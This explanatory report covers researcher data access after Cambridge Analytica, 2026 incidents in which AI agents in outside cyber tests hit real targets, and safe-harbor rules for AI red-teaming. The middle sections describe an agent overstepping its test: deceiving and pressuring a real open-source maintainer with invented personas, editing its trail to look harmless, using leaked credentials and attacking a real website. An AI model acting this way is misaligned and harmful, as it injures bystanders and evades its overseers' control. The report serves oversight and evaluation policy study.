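In June 2019, the political communication scholar Rebekah Tromble told a conference of internet researchers that they needed to get over themselves. *Some Provocations to Social Media Researchers after the Cambridge Analytica Moment* (Bruns, 2019) summarises her speech. Tromble argued that Cambridge Analytica was an academic scandal, since a university researcher's app had collected the data. She thought many other researchers also gathered as much data as they could without a clear question, did too little to protect it, and assumed that anything public was fair to use. She also argued that companies had built their APIs to make money, so researchers could hardly expect companies to keep them open for research that earned nothing.

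Puschmann, the communication scholar who had described a "wild west" in social media research, made a similar case in a published reply to Bruns. He argued that open access put users' privacy at risk and rewarded researchers for building huge datasets. He thought partnerships with companies could bring clearer rules but were not a complete solution.

The financial costs support the view that the scandals caused the loss of access. Facebook paid more than $5.8 billion to the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and its users over the sharing of data. Few companies would keep an API fully open after that, even if they had no critics.

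Bruns answers that Kogan was acting as a developer, not an academic, when he collected the data for SCL. This is true of the contract, but Kogan's app came from his academic work, and university researchers were responsible for the myPersonality leak. Tromble and Puschmann therefore have a strong case that Facebook needed to tighten access, but a weaker one for the cuts it made. Poor data protection by academics is a reason to inspect their security, as the EU's vetting process now does.

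### Separating a cause from an excuse

Facebook restricted access far more than Twitter did in 2018, which suggests that being at the centre of the scandal mattered. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two companies and they differed in other ways. Much of Facebook was private, while most Twitter posts were public, so Facebook had more to protect. The scandal also worried Twitter, so the difference between the two companies may understate its effect.

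Burnat and Davidson match closures on four platforms from 2018 to 2024 with launches of AI products, and find that the two usually happened within six months of each other. This is weak evidence that AI caused the closures, because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any closure will fall near one. The order is also wrong in at least one case, since they pair Twitter's closure with Grok, an AI assistant that Musk's company xAI released in November 2023, nine months after Twitter announced the end of free access.

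Internal documents are better evidence of motive, and some have become public. In December 2018 a British parliamentary committee published Facebook emails from a lawsuit by Six4Three, an app developer that had lost access to friends' data in 2015. Facebook had said it was ending this access to protect privacy. In the emails, executives discussed whether to link access to the money an app's developer brought in, and the committee concluded that companies including Airbnb and Netflix had kept access under special agreements. Facebook said the emails were a misleading selection. The emails suggest that Facebook had commercial as well as privacy reasons for ending access in 2015, but they don't cover its decisions of April 2018.

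There is also direct evidence that Facebook worried about embarrassing data. In July 2021 The New York Times described internal arguments over CrowdTangle, which journalists were using to show how well right-wing commentators did on Facebook. A communications executive complained that the company's own tools were helping journalists spread the wrong story. Six months later Facebook stopped admitting new CrowdTangle users, and it eventually closed the tool. The wish to avoid criticism probably contributed to that decision, and no research scandal was involved.

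Instagram's older API is the clearest case of a scandal changing only when researchers lost access. Facebook had already planned to close it, and researchers lost access about four months early. Facebook had announced no such plan for public pages, so without the scandal, researchers might have kept access to that data or lost it later.

Lukito and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the scandal was widely cited as "the main reason or excuse" for restricting researchers. In 2018 it was probably both. It determined when Facebook acted, gave the company a public justification and made some tightening necessary. Facebook's low regard for outside research helps to explain why the cuts went so far. Twitter and Reddit did not need a scandal to restrict access in 2023, because their data had become worth selling. *The Post-API Age of Social Media Data Access* (Freelon, Monzer and colleagues, 2024) traces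 six platforms over nearly two decades and similarly concludes that access has always depended on company decisions, which scandals, regulation, new leaders and commercial pressure all shape.

Facebook's records from the months before March 17, 2018 could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. If Facebook was already planning to close the page API before the scandal, that would support Bruns's argument. If the idea first appeared in the days after the story broke, alongside legal advice about the FTC, the scandal would be a much more likely cause.

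## What followed when outside tests of AI models reached real people?

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each found that AI models had acted against real people or organisations during their tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, and AISI paused its riskiest tests while it improved its controls. In September, two months after AISI's incident, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. But the US government had begun limiting foreign access to these models before the incident.

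### The AISI incident

AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, has to break in and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the July exercise compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

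Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity model that only invited organisations can use, took 17 of them. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test, taken from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
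|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it influenced later runs by leaving behind accounts and messages that other agents found and used.

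In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

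GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and put a server holding attack code on the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. AISI does not seem to have counted the maintainer's wasted time or the agent's lies to real people as harm.

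AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the agents had been overstepping for up to three days. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI disabled access to the models for all users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. AISI published its account on August 4 and planned an independent review by METR. It had also searched around 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

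### Irregular's misconfigured test

The firm Irregular tests AI companies' models before release. One of its tests checked whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and did not notice that it matched a real internet domain. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

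In the vast majority of runs, the models attacked only the simulated company, but in a handful they attacked the real website instead. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they exploited its weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a production database that the site's owner was using. One model also went to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

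Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release, so even a low rate can produce repeated incidents. With 5,000 simulations per release, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one incident every two releases on average.

The incidents involved more than one developer's models. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on July 29, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's later assessment does not name the company that built the tests, but it is almost certainly Irregular, which says that one of its customers first disclosed the issue on July 30. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked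 real companies*. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library and compromised a security company, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*.

These incidents were hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

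### What the evaluators chose and what the models did

AISI chose to allow internet access and switch off the safeguards. Its prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI had no monitoring designed to stop an agent mid-run.

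AISI also had some warning. On July 21, a week before the discovery, it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it showed that models would use methods their testers had not intended. AISI conceded that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

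But the mistaken prompts can't be the whole explanation. AISI never told the agents to deceive anyone, and in some runs Mythos 5 overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones has made a factual error, which is different from being willing to hurt people. Irregular's tests encouraged this error by telling the models that they were offline. Irregular argues that its main incident reveals little about any particular model, partly because the real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it.

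This excuse is weaker for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. AISI researchers recreated the test with simulated victims and reported the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

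AISI has an interest in attributing the incident to the model rather than to AISI's own test. But on the day it released the study, AISI (2026) also wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards to see what it will do should not count on it to behave well.

### How the incidents differ from earlier scandals

In AISI's most serious case, as in the University of Minnesota's experiment on Linux, open-source maintainers received harmful code from people who did not exist. But the Minnesota researchers planned their deception, as did the Zurich team that posted on Reddit under invented identities. At AISI, a model came up with the deception, and staff stopped it when they found out. AISI and Irregular also did not knowingly hand over anyone's data, unlike Aleksandr Kogan, who supplied Facebook users' personality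 scores to SCL.

The evaluators were careless. In this respect the incidents are closer to AOL's 2006 release of search records, which exposed people the company had not meant to expose. The evaluators' intentions made little difference to the maintainer who received the fake messages, since a stranger had still tried to trick him or her.

The evaluators' intentions matter more for deciding how to prevent another incident. An ethics board could have told the Zurich team to ask for consent, but AISI did not expect its test to involve the maintainer, so it could not have asked for consent beforehand. For AISI, a security specialist who asked what the agents could reach would have been more useful than an ethics board.

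### Pauses and new controls

Anthropic responded to its July disclosures by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks". It also briefly halted its internal tests. Reuters reported on August 31 that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of outside evaluators losing access because of an incident. Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason for pausing the kind of test that had gone wrong. The pause presumably affected evaluators who had made no mistake, as Facebook's cuts in 2018 affected researchers who had nothing to do with Kogan. But the pause was short, and Anthropic also restricted its own staff, which makes it harder to argue that the company used the incidents to escape scrutiny.

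AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber tests. It continued to study the same behaviour in simulations, and on September 28 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the work. AISI had committed to three changes and reported that it had made them:

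- **Internet access.** AISI limits what agents can reach, and staff must justify giving them access at all. Open access used to be standard in its cyber tests.
- **Monitoring.** AISI watches tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an agent that oversteps.
- **Test design.** AISI plans for the possibility that a model will exceed its task, and checks that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

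These controls could make tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. Limiting agents to a list of approved sites is a compromise, but the list has to include whatever tools a capable attacker would want.

Hacking tests are also hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software raises alarms about almost everything it does. A useful monitor has to distinguish the test's targets from everything else. Irregular promised more manual review of what models do. It also wants evaluators to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the previous one. Developers could help by allowing more time, since Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests.

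On August 4, OpenAI said it would review over the following weeks how it handles outside testing, but it did not announce a pause. The review would cover how OpenAI and evaluators agree on the scope of a test, when evaluators may have internet access or a model with weaker safeguards, and when they must stop. It would also set expectations for monitoring, isolation and reporting incidents. OpenAI planned to consult national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers, and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing.

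Clear rules of this kind could have helped both AISI and Irregular. They could also give OpenAI more control over tests of its own models. For example, if OpenAI can refuse any request to lower a model's safeguards, it can prevent an evaluator from learning what the model would do without them. A shared standard for when a developer may refuse would reduce this risk.

### Which new models did AISI not receive?

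Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to add others, including international partners. The British government did not publicly complain. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

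On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

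It is less certain that AISI missed the September 22 models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, inferred from the Politico story that AISI would not get them, but neither company confirmed this. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model Anthropic clearly withheld, and there is no firm evidence that OpenAI withheld any.

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) explains that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that can find weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not fixed them yet, so a country has some reason to want it first. But that gives it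 less reason to withhold the model from a close ally's testers, who might find problems that American agencies miss.

The White House had dropped the request by October 11, when The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI models before release (relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI regained access after 17 days, apparently counting from the Politico story. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then, and it is unclear whether AISI has since tested it. The reversal lets companies share models with AISI but does not require them to, and AISI has no legal power to demand the models.

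### Did the incident lead to the request?

Nothing public shows that AISI's incident led the White House to make its request. The US government was already restricting these models in June, a month before the incident. It temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The Commerce Department was concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards. On June 26, OpenAI said it was limiting the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By July 18, ten days before AISI discovered its incident, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) had described a shift of power from the companies to the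 government.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, around the time of its release and a month after reporting the incident. OpenAI evidently still trusted AISI with a model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the field in which AISI's test had gone wrong. The Astra test is hard to reconcile with the official's claim about every new frontier model, unless American agencies had already finished with Astra.

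The incident was probably not the main reason for the restriction. The White House asked two companies to withhold new models entirely, whereas a response to the incident would likely have focused on cyber tests and on Anthropic, whose model took most of the unsanctioned actions. The official's stated concern was also what the models could do to American systems, not how well AISI could contain them.

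American officials may still have had the incident in mind. Reuters described the White House as weighing the cybersecurity risks of AI after a series of incidents, and by early August the US government had completed its own voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking ability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But these facts are equally consistent with the government wanting to see the models first and with it having lost confidence in AISI. Internal records of the decision could show which it was.

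### The security case for limiting access

Developers had security reasons to limit outside access even before the summer of 2026. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presented the results in May.

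They worry that a thorough outside test requires access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. They list seven risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. An evaluator could expose information by accident, lose control of its login details, or keep access after the test ends. Criminals or a hostile state could then use what they obtained as a weapon. Each organisation given deeper access is another target, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large AI company.

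Hurel and colleagues do not conclude that companies should shut evaluators out. They describe a bad situation for both sides, in which developers withhold access because they fear a leak and evaluators lack the information they need for a useful test. They propose matching the protection to the access:

1. Developers and evaluators would agree on common names for levels of access, which currently vary.
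2. They would rate each type of access against each of the seven risks. An evaluator who can only send a model questions cannot copy its weights, for example, so it needs fewer controls than one who can inspect them.
3. They would choose technical, procedural or contractual safeguards and decide who is responsible for each. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for a limited time.
4. They would update the system as threats, laws and testing methods change.

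This would let a company refuse a particular kind of access for a stated reason, which an evaluator could then address by improving its security. If a company says only that outside testing is too dangerous, the evaluator has no specific problem to fix.

The study has limits. Google, which develops frontier models, supported it, and its risk ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often evaluators leak anything. It also excludes access by government regulators, so it may not fit AISI, which is part of a government department but has no regulatory powers. Its list mainly covers what people might do to a model or with one. In July the models themselves attacked outsiders, and even perfect protection of AISI's and Irregular's login details would not have prevented that.

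Still, giving only necessary access would have helped. That principle normally applies to people, but AISI now applies something similar to agents by requiring a reason for connecting them to the internet.

Keeping tests inside AI companies would not remove the danger either. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face that same July, during a test not run by an outside evaluator. The risk of theft grows with the number of organisations that hold a model, which is a reason to set security standards for evaluators and perhaps to limit how many get the deepest access. But an unsafe test can hurt strangers whoever runs it, so rules on internet access and monitoring should also apply to developers.

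## What would a safe harbor for AI evaluation protect?

A safe harbor for AI evaluation would protect people who test AI models in good faith from being sued by the developers or losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one in March 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, building on the Knight Institute's earlier idea for social platforms. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Some developers have since adopted parts of it, but mostly for security flaws or for evaluators they have approved.

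### Rules against testing

To find out whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. If it refuses, the researcher tries jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An attacker would do the same, so developers' terms generally ban such attempts for everyone. Longpre and colleagues found these bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others. According to Stanford HAI's February 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, companies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

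Developers have sometimes enforced these terms against researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended over public-interest research. They describe only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist who helped show that Midjourney's image generator could closely copy other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from returning.

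It is unclear how common such suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues gave no count and withheld most details to protect the researchers involved. Southen was one of the paper's co-authors. The paper also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But a count would miss researchers who avoided a study because they needed their accounts for other work.

An AI developer also has more control over outside research than a social platform does. Someone banned from a platform can often still read its public posts, but most leading models require an account, and nobody outside the company can see the responses other users get.

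Some developers run programmes that give selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues reported that applicants without connections might never hear back, and that knowing an OpenAI employee seemed to help. They thought this was partly due to small staffs and backlogs. A company that chooses which researchers get access can also leave out its harshest critics.

The table shows how Longpre and colleagues assessed seven developers' policies in early 2024.

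| Developer | Researcher programme | Legal safe harbor | Explains suspensions | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Partial | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbors covered only traditional security flaws, such as one that lets an attacker into other people's accounts. Both companies also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed either company had to trust that company to judge them fairly.

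### How companies responded

OpenAI made the clearest concession. According to a summary of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", but left some doubt about what this included. Cohere already allowed people to test its API by attacking it, but made no explicit legal promise.

Leading developers had made a similar promise before the letter, pledging at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, found that few had kept that promise. Some paid people to report security flaws, but few offered concrete protection for safety research.

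In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled most of this work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of outside red teamers, commissions the tests and decides who does them. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme to study safety and misuse. Anyone can report a security flaw to OpenAI through its bug bounty, which pays for such reports.

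Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who test its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability. They may do only what is "minimally required" to prove the vulnerability exists, and Anthropic asks them to coordinate the timing of publication with it.

This rule suits security flaws better than studies of bias, because one successful break-in proves that a flaw exists. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The scores for one pair could differ by chance, so the researcher needs many pairs to find a pattern, and it is hard to say how many would be "minimally required".

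Both companies have also run contests that pay people to jailbreak particular safeguards. The contests permit testing that the general terms forbid, but the company chooses the target and often the entrants.

### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that any developer could adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise researchers who followed its disclosure rules that it would:

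- not sue them or threaten to;
- treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws;
- not accuse them of violating section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting round digital locks on copyrighted works;
- waive any terms of service that prohibited the testing, for that research only; and
- make it known that they had acted in good faith if somebody else took legal action against them.

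OpenAI had already used this kind of accusation against *The New York Times*. It tried to get the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking. The accusation arose in a lawsuit rather than an ordinary research dispute, but a company could make the same accusation against an academic who used the same prompts.

The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any that it had penalised wrongly. It would offer an appeals process and a researcher programme with independent, timely review. It would also promise not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests.

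In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the developer had opened to testing, and report flaws promptly. They could not invade people's privacy, disrupt services, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The delay before publishing a flaw comes from software security, where it gives a company time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Some AI flaws should be published immediately. If a chatbot gives people the wrong date for an election, voters need to know before the election, and publishing the mistake would barely help attackers.

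These protections would cover any researcher who followed the rules, including a freelance journalist. Working for a university would not protect a professor who broke them.

### Who decides whether an account was closed wrongly?

If a developer sued a researcher who claimed the legal safe harbor, a court could decide whether the researcher had followed the rules. But few people would sue over a closed account. Longpre and colleagues suggested two other ways to settle such cases.

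One option is for universities, nonprofits or government bodies to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would give its researchers access through its own API keys, the codes that identify the account making a request. The developer could trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. Longpre and colleagues proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which developers already donate credits to researchers. They also pointed to the University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for Meta's data.

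They admitted that relying on partners would work badly if developers chose only a few or excluded those critical of them. Partners might also become too cautious. A university that could lose access for all its staff because of one person's mistake has good reason to reject a risky but valuable study.

The alternative leaves approval with the developer but requires it to publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline, give reasons for its decisions and let suspended researchers appeal, preferably to someone independent. The developer could then suspend an account at once for an apparent attack and restore it if the activity turned out to be research. The suspension would still delay the study, and if the developer heard the appeals itself, it would again be judging its own critics.

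### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and it received a petition to exempt research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security research, and a group of academics asked the office to widen the proposed exemption to research on other harmful outputs. A computer crime section of the Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

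Opponents included app developers and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that a broad exemption could cover televisions and disc players with built-in AI. They also argued that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Office had no power to change.

The Office refused the exemption on October 25, 2024, the day of IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The reasoning, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), was more favourable to researchers than the result. The Office considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. But it found that section 1201 was not what stood in researchers' way, and it looked at each barrier they had described:

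- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. Most trial courts that had considered the question did not count this as getting round a digital lock.
- Developers limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that slows down to stay within the limit is obeying it.
- A jailbreak gets a model to produce something it would normally refuse. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Office decided that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate section 1201 either.

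The Office concluded that the main obstacle was that companies run the models on their own servers and can close a researcher's account whether or not section 1201 applies. In support, it quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that a legal safe harbor does not prevent suspensions. They had made this point to argue for adding a technical safe harbor, but the Office used it as a reason to refuse a legal exemption.

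The decision should help a researcher if a company threatens to sue under section 1201 over a jailbreak. But it is not an exemption, and the Center warned that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies. The Office suggested that Congress might want to act.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests in the new round into ten classes, and any exemption for AI research would have to fit one of them. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. The resulting exemptions will run for three years from October 2027. To do better than in 2024, AI researchers would need to identify a study that a digital lock prevents, since the Office has already said it cannot help with closed accounts.

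### Flaw reports and a coordination centre

In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a process for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would file a standard report that identifies the model and version, describes how to reproduce the problem and says whom it could harm. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and would protect the people who sent them. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected.

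A coordination centre would be useful because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, along with any business that has built a product on their models. Software security has had such centres for decades. But a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so the centre would need strong security.

In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended a safe harbor for outside evaluators in its report on frontier AI policy. One of the report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had also co-written the 2024 proposal, so this support was not entirely independent. The AI safety law California enacted that September protects certain employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. It does not stop a developer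 from suing an outside researcher or closing the researcher's account.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to a technical safe harbor that major developers have accepted. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

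Signatories to the code also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free use of their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can refuse if a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full assessment.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code protects evaluators whom a company has accepted under criteria the company publishes, so a journalist who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account gets little protection.

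### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, had pressed the Justice Department to explain how the department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research applied to AI. Without further guidance, the company launched a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026, which its customers could adopt.

According to HackerOne (2026), adopters of the safe harbor promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers whom others sue over authorised work. These promises cover only AI systems the adopter owns or controls.

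HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance addresses the "sole discretion" problem. Under it, an organisation should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to established good practice. But the guidance doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so a company and a researcher could each insist that good practice supports their position.

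The commitments also do not include an explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open. Waiving the terms that forbid a test would remove the usual reason for closing an account, but such a promise would protect researchers better.

HackerOne includes its older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, in every new programme, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. The launch announcement listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but named no company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. HackerOne sells testing services, so it gains if more companies welcome outside testers, but that interest also gives it a reason to make the rules acceptable to both companies and testers.

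### Would the rules have protected researchers in earlier cases?

Suppose the companies in four of the earlier cases had adopted both safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and that these covered research on platforms as well as AI models.

The NYU Ad Observatory would probably have qualified for a safe harbor. Its volunteers had agreed to take part, it collected ads instead of private posts, and anyone could inspect its code. Facebook said the tool threatened other people's privacy, so the outcome would have depended on who judged that claim. An independent reviewer could have read the code, as Mozilla did. If Facebook had kept sole discretion, it would have denied the researchers protection. They would mainly have needed the technical safe harbor, since Facebook never sued them.

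The usual 90-day delay could have hurt the team, though. If it had reported on October 5, 2020, that political ads were missing from Facebook's archive, it might have had to keep the details confidential until January 3, two months after the presidential election. Rules for platform research would need an exception for findings that the public needs quickly and attackers cannot use.

Aleksandr Kogan would not have qualified for a safe harbor, because he collected data about participants' friends without the friends' consent. But that would not have stopped him, since a safe harbor determines whom a company may punish, and Facebook's API already gave him the data. To prevent a leak like Kogan's, Facebook had to stop sharing friends' data through its API, which it did in 2015.

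The Zurich team would also have failed to qualify for protection, even though a university committee had reviewed its plans. The team profiled Reddit users without their consent and deceived them about who was writing to them. The AI developers could have excused the team for misusing their models, but they could not have given it permission to experiment on Reddit's users. The team would have had a much better claim to protection if it had tested the models on a downloaded copy of old posts and asked volunteers to judge the replies.

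AISI is the hardest case. It did not need a safe harbor to begin testing, because the models' developers were cooperating. But a university team might run the same test from an ordinary account, also looking for a dangerous ability and with no intent to attack anyone.

Longpre and colleagues adapted their definition of good faith from the Justice Department's, which requires researchers not only to mean well but also to test in a way designed to avoid harm. AISI gave agents open internet access with no monitor that could stop them partway through. A university team that did the same should probably lose its protection, because researchers would have little reason to spend money on containing their tests if good intentions were enough.

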